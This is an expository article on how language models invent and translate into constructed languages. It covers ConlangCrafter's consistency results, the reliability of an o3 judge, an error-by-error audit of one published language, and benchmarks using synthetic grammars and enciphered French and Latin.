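Suppose a model translating into the toy language gives the correct plural ending a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.6, the wrong ending's probability falls to about 2.5%, and at 1.4 it rises to about 17%. Alper and colleagues also used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once they make up 95% of the probability. At 0.6, this would eliminate the wrong ending because the correct one alone has more than 95%.

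Raising the temperature is a common way to get more varied text. Alper and colleagues compared it with their random choice of features, leaving out the critic and editor in every case.

| Temperature | Random features | Diversity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No | 0.46 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.08 |
| 1.0 | No | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.40 ± 0.09 |
| 1.4 | No | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.03 |
| 1.6 | No | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.06 |
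| 0.6 | Yes | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.05 |

Without random features, consistency fell from 0.59 to 0.25 as the temperature rose. Random features produced more variety than any temperature setting did, with a consistency of 0.43. This supports the argument for choosing features at random. High temperature makes every token less predictable, including the endings and word order in a translation that should follow fixed rules. A random number generator picks features, such as verb-first word order, only once, when the language is designed. The model can then write and use the grammar at a low temperature.

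The first row has the highest consistency score in the paper, 0.59, and deserves more attention than Alper and colleagues give it. The full system, which includes the critic and editor, scored 0.54, but the standard errors are too large to tell which is better. At a temperature of 0.6, adding random features reduced consistency from 0.59 to 0.43 and raised diversity from 0.46 to 0.60. The critic and editor then recovered most of the lost consistency.

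This may also explain why random features don't appear to lower consistency in the ablation. The version with separate steps but no random features scored 0.52 for diversity and 0.40 for consistency, which is close to the results at a temperature of 1.0 and far from those at 0.6. The version with random features has the same scores as the last row of the temperature table, which used 0.6. If the version without random features ran at a higher temperature, the ablation changed two things at once, and the gain in consistency from the lower temperature hid the loss from the random features. The difference could also be chance.

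Someone who wants a usable language and doesn't mind a fairly ordinary one might therefore do best with separate steps, a low temperature and no random features. Such languages had a diversity of 0.46, slightly above that of real languages, and didn't need the resource-intensive loops. Adding the critic and editor might improve them further, but neither table includes that combination.

ConlangCrafter's only explanation for why unusual languages are harder to keep consistent is that they may be more logically challenging. A random draw can combine features that rarely occur together in real languages, which leaves the model with fewer familiar patterns to follow. It may also produce a language with more rules to obey in each sentence, which can lower the score even if no single rule is harder.

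### How far to trust the judge

All these consistency scores depend on o3, which could overlook errors or report ones that aren't there. To check its judgments, two doctoral students in linguistics rated 200 translations by one of the models, ten for each of 20 languages. They gave each translation 0 for inconsistent, 1 for mostly consistent or 2 for fully consistent. This and the check of the language features took about 35 hours in total.

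The linguistics students' average ratings and o3's verdicts had a Spearman correlation of 0.68, on a scale where 1 means two rankings are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. So o3 usually gave better verdicts to the translations that the students rated higher, but with plenty of exceptions.

The students agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The weighting makes a disagreement between 0 and 2 count four times as much as one between 1 and 2. Alper and colleagues attribute the disagreements to underspecified grammars and the difficulty of weighing small errors against large ones, and they say such figures are normal when people evaluate generated text. That may be so, but the disagreements also limit what a "correct" verdict on a translation can mean, even when the judge has the complete rules.

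The students saw o3's verdict and reasons beside each translation, which weakens the check. They were told that the verdicts might be wrong and that they could use them as a hint. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced the ratings, but they had found in a pilot test that judging from scratch took too much work. They point out that the students readily corrected o3, so the students did not simply copy its verdicts. The students may still have looked hardest where o3 reported a problem and missed errors that it had missed. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower than 0.68, and rating even a small set of translations without the hints would give a better idea of how much lower.

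On average, o3 was stricter than the linguists. This may be partly because o3, unlike the linguists, wasn't explicitly told to accept new words and rules that fitted the sketch. Its prompt lists these additions as "claimed" without saying how to treat them. More than 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations might therefore be fully consistent by the linguists' standards. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the exact percentages because o3 judged both. It isn't perfectly reliable, though, because ConlangCrafter deliberately expands its grammars, which gives the judge more rules to check.

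### An earlier measure and later models

The paper's first preprint, from 2025, also reported language consistency separately from the translation score. Taguchi and Sproat describe language consistency as the proportion of generated sentences judged consistent. They note that DeepSeek-R1 did better with the full system on every measure, but that both Gemini models seemed to do better on language consistency with the single prompt. The published paper has only the translation-based measure, on which the full system scores highest with all three models.

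The two results can both be right. The single prompt produced plainer languages, which are easier to describe without contradictions. The model might still translate badly into such a language, especially when it had to write the translations in the same response with no chance to revise them. But the preprint's result weakens the claim that ConlangCrafter makes invented languages more consistent in general. The published evidence is about translations, and it is strongest for two of the three models.

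The sample sizes also differ between versions. Alper and colleagues reported 16 to 24 languages per setting in the published paper and 17 to 21 in a preprint with the same main scores. The difference is too small to change the conclusions.

Alper said in an interview for the University of Miami's *This AI tool doesn’t just speak languages—it invents them* that if you just ask for a language, the model "will give you something that doesn't make sense". The team's own results are better than this suggests. A judge that accepted no faults passed about a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's single-prompt translations.

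The models in the study all date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models at the end of 2026. The University of Miami article reports that the team has made more than 60 languages and shared its code, but mentions no tests of newer models. The published paper leaves testing a wider range of models to future work. At the price Alper and colleagues paid for DeepSeek-R1, inventing 20 languages and translating the test sentences would cost about 80 dollars, plus the cost of the judge.

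## One published language checked against its own rules

Alper and colleagues print one complete ConlangCrafter language in their appendix, with a sound system, a grammar, a dictionary of 102 entries and translations of "The big dog is sleeping" and "Where is my book?". A third translation, of "She will give him water", appears in their table of sample sentences. The language has no name. The paper mentions it while discussing Gemini 2.5 Pro's languages, so it probably came from that model. The closest real language, by the features in the World Atlas of Language Structures, is Canela in Brazil, which matches it on only 56.2% of them.

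Alper and colleagues do not comment on the language's faults. The findings below come from an independent comparison of the printed words and examples with the printed rules, which anyone with the appendix can repeat. Alper and colleagues' 2025 preprint contains the same text, including the faults, so they apparently published the system's output without correcting it by hand.

One language is enough to show that a kind of fault can get past ConlangCrafter's critic and editor, but not to estimate how often that happens. The paper also does not explain why this language was chosen.

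### The sound rules

The language has 18 consonants and 9 vowels. Two groups of consonants have special rules. Ejectives (*pʼ*, *tʼ*, *kʼ* and *qʼ*) are popping sounds that a speaker makes by closing the vocal cords and squeezing the air above them. The apostrophe is part of the letter, so *k* and *kʼ* are different consonants. Prenasalized stops (*ᵐb*, *ⁿd* and *ᵑɡ*) begin with a short *m*, *n* or *ng* but count as single consonants.

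The vowels differ in two ways. They can be front vowels, such as *i*, or back vowels, such as *u*, and they also differ in the position of the tongue root. The speaker pushes the tongue root forward for a +ATR ("advanced tongue root") vowel, which widens the throat, and keeps it back for a −ATR vowel. Many West and East African languages make this distinction. To an English speaker, +ATR *i* and −ATR *ɪ* sound roughly like the vowels of "beat" and "bit".

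| | Front | Central | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| +ATR | *i*, *e* | | *u*, *o* |
| −ATR | *ɪ*, *ɛ* | *a* | *ʊ*, *ɔ* |

The sketch has five rules about sounds:

- Every syllable is one consonant followed by one vowel.
- The vowels of a word are either all +ATR or all −ATR.
- They are also either all front or all back, except that *a* can go with either group. For the tongue root, *a* always counts as −ATR.
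- Only a −ATR vowel can follow an ejective, and only a +ATR vowel can follow a prenasalized stop.
- Prefixes and suffixes change their vowels to match the root of the word.

Linguists call this kind of matching vowel harmony, and it occurs in natural languages such as Turkish and Finnish, which have front/back harmony. In this language, an ejective makes the whole word −ATR and a prenasalized stop makes it +ATR, so no regular word can contain both.

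### The grammar and "Ejective Displacement"

The verb comes first, then the subject, then the object. The verb has a prefix for each participant: *to-* or *tʊ-* for the agent (someone who acts on purpose), and *no-* or *nɔ-* for the patient (someone or something that undergoes the action or is in a state). *To-hoto hoto* means "The man runs" (*hoto* means both "run" and "man"), and *Nɔ-kʼɔsa pʼɛla* means "The rock broke". Nouns never change for case or number.

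Adjectives and possessors normally come before their noun, but under a rule named Ejective Displacement in the sketch, word order depends on which of the words contains an ejective.

| Word with an ejective | Order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Adjective, possessor, noun | *ᵐbulo hoto quno*, "the big man's house" |
| Adjective or possessor | That word moves to the end | *hoto quno pʼɛla*, "the man's small house" |
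| Main noun | Noun, possessor, adjective | *pʼɛla hoto ᵐbulo*, "the man's big rock" |

(*Pʼɛla* means both "small" and "rock", a harmless double meaning like those in Glorp.)

Ejective Displacement is the most original rule in the language, and the paper lists it as a key feature. To apply it, a model has to check the spelling of each word before deciding on the order.

### Examples that break the displacement rule

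The grammar illustrates the rule by contrasting "rock" with "dog". "Rock" is *pʼɛla*, which begins with an ejective, so "the big rock" is correctly *pʼɛla ᵐbulo*. "Dog" is *jɔkʼɔ*, which the grammar marks "no ejective", so the grammar puts the adjective first in "small dog", *pɛlɛ jɔkʼɔ*.

But *jɔkʼɔ* does contain an ejective, the *kʼ* in the middle. The word's dictionary entry correctly lists the *kʼ* as a trigger for Ejective Displacement, so "small dog" should be *jɔkʼɔ pɛlɛ*. The wrong order also appears in a full example sentence, *Tʊ-nɔ-sɔtʼa ᵐbulo wɛjɛ pɛlɛ jɔkʼɔ*, "The big child sees the small dog".

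The printed sketch needs one of two simple repairs. One is to reverse the words in both examples. The other is to respell "dog" as *jɔkɔ* throughout and delete the dictionary note, which would make the examples correct as they stand.

A less obvious error is in "the chief's big house", which appears as *quno ᵐbulo tʼʊha*, literally "house big chief". *Tʼʊha* "chief" has an ejective, so it belongs at the end. *ᵐbulo* "big" and *quno* "house" have none, so they should keep their normal order, giving *ᵐbulo quno tʼʊha*. Reading the phrase as "the big chief's house" does not fix the error, because "chief" would then be the main noun of "big chief" and would have to come before the adjective.

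A third case is harder to judge. The grammar puts a relative clause directly before its noun, as in its example *sɔtʼa jɔkʼɔ hoto*, "the man who saw the dog" (literally "see dog man"). The clause contains two ejectives, so if it counts as a modifier, Ejective Displacement should move it after "man". The sketch defines normal order only for adjectives and possessors, so the example may be fine, but a careful grammar would make clear whether the rule applies to relative clauses.

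### Words with forbidden vowels

All 102 dictionary entries obey the syllable rule and use only consonants from the chart, but thirteen break at least one vowel rule. Only two of those thirteen are marked as irregular.

| Entries | Fault | Labelled irregular |
|---|---|---|
| *kʼaⁿda* "sleep", *ᵑɡaja* "river" | −ATR vowel after a prenasalized stop | Yes |
| *kʼi* (marks a completed action) | +ATR vowel after an ejective | No |
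| *lɔkʼo* "blood" | Mixes −ATR and +ATR vowels, with a +ATR vowel after an ejective | No |
| *muna* "moon", *sani* "good", *haje* "who", *hɛje* "they", *lɛle* "where" | Mix −ATR and +ATR vowels | No |
| *ᵑɡino* "think", *ᵑɡoᵐbiso* "gather", *koke* "why", *soje* "you" (plural) | Mix front and back vowels | No |

Several entries contradict themselves by assigning a word to a vowel class that its vowels don't all fit. *Lɔkʼo* has the label "−ATR back", but its last vowel is the +ATR *o*. The correct form would be *lɔkʼɔ*. *Muna* has the label "+ATR back" although it contains *a*.

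*Muna*, *sani* and *haje* each combine *a* with a +ATR vowel. If *a* were neutral for tongue root as well as for front and back, all three would be regular. The model may have followed that simpler rule when it wrote them, but the stated rule explicitly classes *a* as −ATR.

*Hɛje* and *soje* are formed with a plural ending, *-je*. The ending works in *meje* "we", from *me* "I", because the vowels already match. After *hɛ* "he, she, it" and *so* "you", vowel harmony should change the ending, producing *hɛjɛ* and *sojo*.

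*ᵑɡoᵐbiso* first appears in the phonology section, in a list of 26 sample words just after the harmony rules. One other word on that list breaks the rules, *huti*, which has a back vowel followed by a front one. *Huti* does not appear in the dictionary. So the model was already breaking its harmony rules before it had written any grammar.

The dictionary also has gaps. The grammar uses *hoto* to mean "run" and *pɛlɛ* to mean "small", but the dictionary defines *hoto* only as "man" and has no entry for *pɛlɛ*. These omissions do not contradict anything, but someone who looked up *hoto* would translate the sentence for "The man runs" as "man man".

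### Prefixes for back vowels only

According to both the grammar and the dictionary, the verb prefixes match the root in tongue root and front/back quality. But the only forms are *to-*, *tʊ-*, *no-* and *nɔ-*, which all have back vowels, so no prefix fits a verb with front vowels, such as *pete* "swim".

The model used the back forms anyway. The entry for *kʼi* includes the example *to-pete*, where the rules would require something like *te-pete*. The same error appears in the translation of "She will give him water", where the verb *tʊ-nɔ-pʼajɛ* has two back-vowel prefixes on *pʼajɛ* "give", a root that the dictionary classifies as front.

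The suffixes show how the model could have avoided this. The grammar gives only the back-vowel forms *-lo* and *-lɔ* for the causative suffix, which turns "eat" into "feed". The dictionary adds the front-vowel forms *-le* and *-lɛ*, and correctly derives *lɛpɛ-lɛ* "feed" from *lɛpɛ* "eat". It does the same for the suffix meaning "each other". These additions follow from the harmony rule, so they are fair extensions of the grammar.

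### Exceptions written into the dictionary

The entry for *kʼaⁿda* "sleep" states that *ⁿd* before *a* violates the sound rule and marks the word as irregular. The entry for *ᵑɡaja* "river" has a similar note.

Natural languages have exceptions to vowel harmony too. Kyrgyz has a vowel in words borrowed from Persian that doesn't take part in harmony. But such exceptions have a history that helps a learner predict which words will be irregular. The notes on *kʼaⁿda* and *ᵑɡaja* mark the words as breaking the rule but give no reason.

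It is unclear when the model wrote these notes. The dictionary prompt includes a column for irregularities, so the model may have declared them as it invented the words, or the editor may have added them after the critic flagged the words. Either way, they work like after-the-fact exceptions to phonological rules that were stated as absolute. Respelling the words would have been simpler. *Kʼaⁿda* needs a different consonant because no vowels suit both *kʼ* and *ⁿd*, but *kʼana* would work.

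The note on *wɔpʼa* "sky" is odder because it describes an exception that doesn't exist. It describes the *pʼ* as a "historical ejective" and the word as an irregular trigger of Ejective Displacement, "lacking an overt ejective". But the word is spelled with the ejective *pʼ*, so it triggers the rule regularly. Perhaps an earlier draft had *wɔpa*, and a later edit changed the word but not the note, though the printed text doesn't show whether this happened.

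The entry for *qʼatʼa* "be on fire" includes a similar explanation. It derives the verb from *kʼatʼa* "fire" through a "plausible" sound shift that keeps the verb distinct from the noun. Nothing forbids this, but the model used *tʼaka* for both "spear" and "to spear", and *pete* for both "fish" and "swim".

### Verbs with no possible negative

The faults so far are in particular words and examples. In one case, two general rules conflict.

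To negate a verb, a speaker puts *kʼa* after it and changes all the verb's vowels to −ATR. "The man runs" is *To-hoto hoto*, and "The man does not run" is *Tʊ-hɔtɔ kʼa hoto*. This works for *hoto*, but *ⁿdemi* "know" begins with a prenasalized stop. The negation rule would turn it into *ⁿdɛmɪ*, and the sound rules do not allow *ɛ* after *ⁿd*. Leaving the vowels unchanged would break the negation rule instead.

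So the language has no correct way to say that somebody does not know something. It also has no correct way to negate *ᵑɡino* "think" or *ᵑɡoᵐbiso* "gather", even with their vowels repaired. This is the same kind of fault as the plural *-ka* in the toy language without a *k*.

ConlangCrafter's test sentences would not reveal the problem, because the only negative one is "I do not see three cats", and its verb, *sɔtʼa* "see", already has −ATR vowels.

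The particle *kʼi* breaks the grammar as well as the sound rules. According to the grammar, particles for tense, aspect and mood come before the verb, and they distinguish only between real events and future or hypothetical ones. But *kʼi* comes after the verb and marks a completed action.

### "The big dog is sleeping"

The sketch contains every word needed for this sentence, and the rules leave little choice about how to combine them.

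The verb "sleep" is *kʼaⁿda*. A sleeping dog is in a state and does not act on purpose, so the verb takes the patient prefix, in the form *nɔ-* to match the −ATR root. Present events need no particle. The subject follows the verb. Since *jɔkʼɔ* "dog" contains an ejective, it comes before its adjective, *ᵐbulo* "big". The result has three words:

| Version | Sentence | Gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the stated rules | *Nɔ-kʼaⁿda jɔkʼɔ ᵐbulo.* | PAT-sleep dog big |
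| Printed translation | *Nɔ-kʼaⁿda jɔkʼɔ. To-hoto ᵐbulo hɛ.* | PAT-sleep dog.SG.ABS 3SG.N.ABS-be.STAT big.ADJ PRF |

PAT marks the patient prefix. The printed translation begins correctly, with "The dog sleeps". The model then adds a second sentence intended to mean "It is big".

To do this, it gives new meanings to three forms that the sketch already defined. *To-*, the prefix for someone acting on purpose, becomes a prefix for a non-human third person. *Hoto*, "run" or "man", becomes "to be". *Hɛ*, "he, she, it", becomes a particle for perfective aspect. Perfective aspect presents an event as a completed whole, so it doesn't fit a dog that is still asleep or one that is big. Someone who knew only the sketch would read the second sentence as something like "The big one runs".

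The gloss also wrongly labels "dog" as singular (SG) and absolutive (ABS), although nouns in this language have neither number nor case. Some languages use the absolutive case for the subject of a verb like "sleep". The word *jɔkʼɔ* itself is unchanged, so the error is only in the description, but it would still count against the translation.

The model gives a new rule as the reason for the second sentence: an adjective cannot stand beside a noun whose vowels differ from its own in tongue root. *ᵐbulo* is +ATR and *jɔkʼɔ* is −ATR, so the adjective supposedly needs a separate sentence. But the sketch applies harmony only within a word, and the grammar's own examples contradict the new rule. "Big child" is *ᵐbulo wɛjɛ*, with a +ATR adjective directly beside a −ATR noun. "Big rock", *pʼɛla ᵐbulo*, has the structure that "big dog" needs.

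This example shows why a justification should not count as evidence that a translation is correct. The justification uses the right terms and cites what languages with strong vowel harmony commonly do, so it would persuade many readers who did not go back to the page with the "big child" example.

The new rule doesn't fit the sentence it is supposed to explain. It requires a pronoun that refers back to the dog. The sketch's pronoun for "it", *hɛ*, is in a suitable place, but the model lists it as an aspect particle. Even if *hɛ* is read as "it", *hoto* would need a new meaning, and the verb would need *no-* instead of *to-* because being big is a state.

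Two problems in the sketch complicate the translation, but neither leads to the printed version. *Kʼaⁿda* breaks the sound rules, so a translation that uses it is regular only if one accepts the dictionary's exception. The grammar is also wrong about whether "dog" contains an ejective, which leaves two candidates for "big dog", *jɔkʼɔ ᵐbulo* and *ᵐbulo jɔkʼɔ*. Both put the adjective beside the noun, and neither requires a new word.

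### "Where is my book?"

The second translation, *Lɛle nɔ-kɔpɔ sɔpɔ me*, is much better. Its gloss is "where PAT-exist book-1SG", and 1SG stands for "I" or "my".

The sketch has no words for "book" or for being in a place, so the model invents *sɔpɔ* and *kɔpɔ*. Both obey all the sound rules. The question word comes first, as the grammar requires, and the verb comes before its subject. *Nɔ-* is the right prefix for something that merely exists somewhere, and its vowel matches the root. *Lɛle* "where" breaks vowel harmony, but that word comes from the sketch.

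The gloss and the word list each contain a small slip. The hyphen in "book-1SG" would make "my" a suffix, but *me* is a separate word in the sentence. The list of new words includes *hoto* "to be", which the sentence does not use.

The difficult part is *sɔpɔ me*, "my book", where the possessor follows the noun. The model proposes this order as a new rule for pronouns, on the grounds that the sketch covers only noun possessors, as in *hoto quno*, "the man's house".

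That argument has some merit. All the grammar's examples of possession involve nouns, and its section on pronouns describes them only as subjects and objects. Languages often treat noun and pronoun possessors differently. French puts the possessor last in *le livre de Paul* ("Paul's book") but first in *mon livre* ("my book"). The grammar also says only that noun phrases "typically" follow the usual order, which allows exceptions.

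However, the grammar places possessors before their noun and does not limit this rule to possessors that are nouns. "My" is a possessor, and neither *me* nor *sɔpɔ* contains an ejective that would change the normal order, so the phrase should be *me sɔpɔ*. The translation prompt allowed new grammar only for constructions that the sketch had not specified. If the general rule covers "my", the model replaced an existing rule instead of filling a gap.

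The second reading seems slightly stronger, because the existing rule gives a clear answer and no new one was necessary. But the wording doesn't settle it, and competent linguists could disagree. Cases like this may partly explain why the two linguistics students who rated ConlangCrafter's translations agreed only moderately.

The new rule is also said to override Ejective Displacement. This makes no difference for a simple phrase such as "my dog", because Ejective Displacement already puts *jɔkʼɔ* first, so both rules give *jɔkʼɔ me*.

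### Sorting the faults

Much of the language follows its stated grammar. The negative *Tʊ-hɔtɔ kʼa hoto*, the question *Haje tʊ-nɔ-sɔtʼa jɔkʼɔ?* ("Who sees the dog?") and the phrase *pʼɛla hoto ᵐbulo* ("the man's big rock") are all correct except for the mismatched vowels in *haje*. "She will give him water" is *Se tʊ-nɔ-pʼajɛ hɛ wuwolo hɛ tu*, literally "will give she water him to". The future particle, prefixes, word order and position of "to" all follow the rules, *hɛ* has its proper meaning, and only the vowels of the prefixes are wrong.

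In the table below, an extension is a new word or form that fills a gap in the sketch.

| Finding | Class | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| *pɛlɛ jɔkʼɔ* "small dog" | Contradiction | Reverse the order, or respell "dog" as *jɔkɔ* |
| *quno ᵐbulo tʼʊha* "the chief's big house" | Contradiction | *ᵐbulo quno tʼʊha* |
| Eleven unlabelled words with forbidden vowels | Contradiction | Respell them; making *a* neutral would save three |
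| Prefixes with no front forms | Contradiction | Add the forms, or limit the rule to tongue root |
| Negatives of "know", "think" and "gather" | Contradiction | Exempt these verbs from the vowel change |
| *kʼi* after the verb | Contradiction | Allow aspect particles after the verb, and respell this one *kʼɪ* |
| *To-hoto ᵐbulo hɛ* "It is big" | Contradiction | Delete it and add *ᵐbulo* to the first sentence |
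| *kʼaⁿda* "sleep", *ᵑɡaja* "river" | Exception | Respell them |
| *wɔpʼa* "sky" | Exception, unnecessary | Delete the note |
| *-le*, *-lɛ*, *-se*, *-sɛ* | Extension | None needed |
| *kɔpɔ* "be in a place", *sɔpɔ* "book" | Extension | None needed |
| *sɔpɔ me* "my book" | Undecided | State where pronoun possessors go |
| *sɔtʼa jɔkʼɔ hoto* "the man who saw the dog" | Undecided | State whether Ejective Displacement applies to clauses |

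## Invented grammars with exact answers

Some phrases in ConlangCrafter's published language can't be judged correct or incorrect because the grammar sketch doesn't specify, for example, where "my" goes. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the language themselves, with complete and consistent rules. Each sentence then has one correct translation or a short list of them, and a program can check the answer without a judge model. Because the model doesn't invent the language, these experiments test only whether it can apply the rules in its prompt.

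### One grammar for two languages

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) gave models a grammar that defines two artificial languages at once and asked them to translate from one into the other. In a synchronous context-free grammar, every rule has two halves, one for each language. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its category regardless of the neighbouring words.

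A program generates a sentence by starting with the category "sentence" and replacing each category with its parts until only words remain. It makes the same choices in both languages, so it produces a sentence and its correct translation.

The prompt that Petty and colleagues print includes the sentence *sirlob rofxew livhuj*. In simplified form, the rules needed to translate it are these:

| Category | First language | Second language |
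|---|---|---|
| Sentence | subject + predicate | predicate + subject |
| Predicate | verb + object | object + verb |
| Name | *sirlob* | *zatpuj* |
| Name | *livhuj* | *vacfaq* |
| Verb | *rofxew* | *tuvrol* |

*Sirlob* is the subject, *rofxew* the verb and *livhuj* the object. The second language puts the predicate before the subject and the object before the verb, so the translation is *vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj*. A model that looked up all three words correctly but kept the original order would write *zatpuj tuvrol vacfaq*. If the original meant "Anna saw Ben", the model's sentence would mean "Ben saw Anna" in the second language.

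The words are random strings, so no model could have learned either language in training. Petty and colleagues varied the number of rules, the length of the sentences, the word order, the verb endings and the script. They tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Google's Gemma 3, and let the models reason before answering. Their main measure was exact match, which counts a translation as correct only if it is identical to the one the grammar produces. The table also gives chrF++, a common score for partial overlap.

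| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, exact match | GPT-5, chrF++ | GPT-5-mini, exact match | GPT-5-mini, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 117 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 837 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 4,037 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 8,037 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

GPT-5 was almost perfect with about 100 rules but got fewer than half the sentences right with 8,037. It also did worse on longer sentences, with an exact-match score of 0.95 for sentences of about five words and 0.73 for those of about 36. The Gemma models got no exact matches in this test. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may well handle larger grammars.

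The larger grammars seem to differ mainly in their dictionaries. The printed grammar has 57 rules, and 20 of them are entries for nouns, names, verbs and adjectives. The sizes of all the other grammars are consistent with the same 37 other rules plus a longer word list. Petty and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of applying more rules to longer sentences, but much of it seems to come from trouble finding the right dictionary entry. GPT-5's most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the second language, leaving a word from the first language untranslated, and omitting words.

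Word order was a problem only for the weaker models. In a separate test, the first language always had subject-verb-object order, and the order of the second varied. This made almost no difference for GPT-5. Petty and colleagues draw that conclusion in general, but it doesn't hold for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5 models. With 46 rules, GPT-5-nano got 89% of the sentences right when both languages had the same order, 12% when the second language put the verb last, and 8% when it put the object first. With either changed order, it still produced exactly the right words about 80% of the time, but usually in the wrong order, as in *Lume nemika sero*.

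### How a wrong translation gets a high score

Researchers use overlap scores because a natural-language sentence usually has many good translations, and a good one may differ from the reference. One such score, chrF++, compares single words, pairs of words, and runs of one to six characters.

Suppose the toy language from the first section marks the past with *-ne* and the future with *-ni*, and puts the one who sees before the one who is seen.

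| Version | Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | *Vasine toluka pado nemika lume* | Big dogs saw red birds |
| Model's answer | *Vasini toluka pado nemika lume* | Big dogs will see red birds |

The answer breaks the tense rule, but 25 of its 26 letters match, as do 23 of 25 letter pairs, and so on down to 15 of 21 six-letter runs. Four of five words and three of four word pairs also match. The chrF++ score is the average of these eight shares, 0.83, while the exact-match score is 0. The full chrF++ formula penalizes missing text more than extra text, but this makes no difference here because the sentences are equally long.

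A grammatical rule often affects only a letter or two, so breaking it lowers an overlap score only slightly, and even less in a longer sentence. Petty and colleagues found that overlap scores overestimated accuracy in every condition, often by more as the task got harder. With 8,037 rules, GPT-5 had a nearly perfect chrF++ score of 0.91, although more than half of its translations contained an error.

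Exact match has the opposite weakness, because it gives an answer with one wrong ending the same zero as complete nonsense. It also works only if the researchers know every acceptable answer, so it would not work for ConlangCrafter's translations, in which the model may add words of its own.

### Agreement and script

The tests of verb endings should be the most relevant to invented grammars, but they are hard to interpret. In some of the languages, verbs agree with their subjects in person and number, as "sings" does in "she sings". With the smallest grammars, GPT-5 had an exact-match score of 0.996 when neither language had agreement and between 0.40 and 0.45 when at least one did.

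Petty and colleagues conclude that agreement makes translation much harder. But when only the first language had agreement, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini got identical scores on the four smallest grammars: 0.400, 0.421, 0.421 and 0.312. Two models that differ so much on large dictionaries are unlikely to tie four times in a row unless something in the test limited their scores.

The scoring was also too lenient for the experiment to measure how often a model obeys an agreement rule. When only the second language had agreement, a verb in the first language corresponded to several forms in the second. Petty and colleagues accepted any of those forms, even one for the wrong person, although the subject usually showed which was right. With the smallest grammars, 41% of GPT-5's translations got credit, but only 28% contained exactly the words of the reference.

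The results for script are clearer. The rules stayed the same while the second language's words appeared in Latin, Cyrillic or Hebrew letters. GPT-5 scored at least 0.98 in all three scripts with 46 rules. With 8,026 rules, it scored 0.21 in Latin script, 0.15 in Cyrillic and 0.16 in Hebrew. GPT-5-mini did worse with Hebrew script than with Cyrillic.

When the Hebrew words included the marks that show vowels, every model scored zero on every grammar, even though GPT-5's chrF++ score reached 0.50. Petty and colleagues suggest that models drift toward character sequences resembling those in their training data. String comparison may also have contributed, because Unicode stores the marks as separate characters, and two words that look the same can store them in different orders. Either way, a model can fail to write a correct sentence for reasons unrelated to grammar.

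### French and Latin in cipher

Formal rules are much tidier than the prose of a language sketch. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) used ordinary grammar-book explanations adapted from Wikipedia's pages on French and Latin. To stop the model from relying on what it had learned of these languages in training, they enciphered every French or Latin word in the prompt.

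The cipher had to hide the language without destroying its patterns. Models can decode a simple code that swaps each letter for another, while modern encryption would scramble the regular endings. Marmonier and colleagues therefore replaced some letters with single letters and others with pairs, using a new random key for each test item. Within one item, a letter always has the same replacement.

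In Marmonier and colleagues' example, *cheval* "horse" becomes *jeugzorc*. The French plural is the irregular *chevaux*, not *chevals*, so the correct enciphered plural is *jeugzorvàt*. A model that added the regular plural ending would write *jeugzorcçà*. To get the right form, a model has to apply the explanation that nouns ending in *-al* usually change to *-aux*, with both endings in cipher. The researchers also reversed the letters in half the French items, which turned suffixes into prefixes, and rewrote the grammar to match.

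GPT-4o-mini was tested in December 2024 on 14 types of phrase or sentence, with 100 items for each. The model always received the necessary dictionary entries. In some versions it also got translated examples from a grammar book, and in others the excerpts containing those examples. Any gain from the excerpts over the examples alone should come from the explanations in the excerpts.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model translated from English and reasoned before answering. The last column gives results for a version that Marmonier and colleagues trained on worked solutions.

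| Type of item | Dictionary | With examples | With grammar | With grammar, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French plural nouns | 0 | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| French masculine plurals with adjectives | 0 | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| French feminine plurals with adjectives | 0 | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| French verb forms | 0 | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| French masculine plurals with adjectives and a relative clause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
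| Latin sentences with a direct object | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of all 14 types | 0 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 62.9 |

The explanations clearly helped with simple plurals, but the benefit almost disappeared when the model had to apply one more rule. The dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine singular, so a feminine plural requires two changes, and accuracy fell from 31% to 3%. Translating into English was easier, and accuracy averaged 32.4% with the grammar and 22.8% with the examples.

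Training raised the average to 62.9%, and the trained model was still using the grammar. It scored 0 with only the dictionary and 1.4% with examples, so it had not learned to break the cipher. However, the training data contained only French, and the average combines about 88% on the French items with less than 1% on the Latin ones, which training did not improve. Training made the results worse in the other direction, from enciphered Latin into English.

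Training on simpler French grammar also failed to prepare the model for harder grammar. The training had seven stages of increasing difficulty, and after the first five the model still scored 0 on the last two. Training on harder grammar carried over better to simpler grammar. After training on only the fifth and seventh stages, the model scored 92% on simple plurals.

An invented language is more like the Latin test than the French one, because its grammar will not match what the model was trained on. The experiment covered one small model that was already old by 2026, so its low scores are weak evidence about current systems. The failure to generalise is more important, since a model can get very good at following one family of written rules without learning to follow written rules in general.

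### Familiar words in existing languages

A model may also translate well into a constructed language because most of the vocabulary is familiar from training. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected translations for 21 existing conlangs and tested 12 models on them. Some, such as Interlingua, take their vocabulary from natural languages, while others, such as Klingon, have mostly invented words. The models received a sentence to translate but no grammar.

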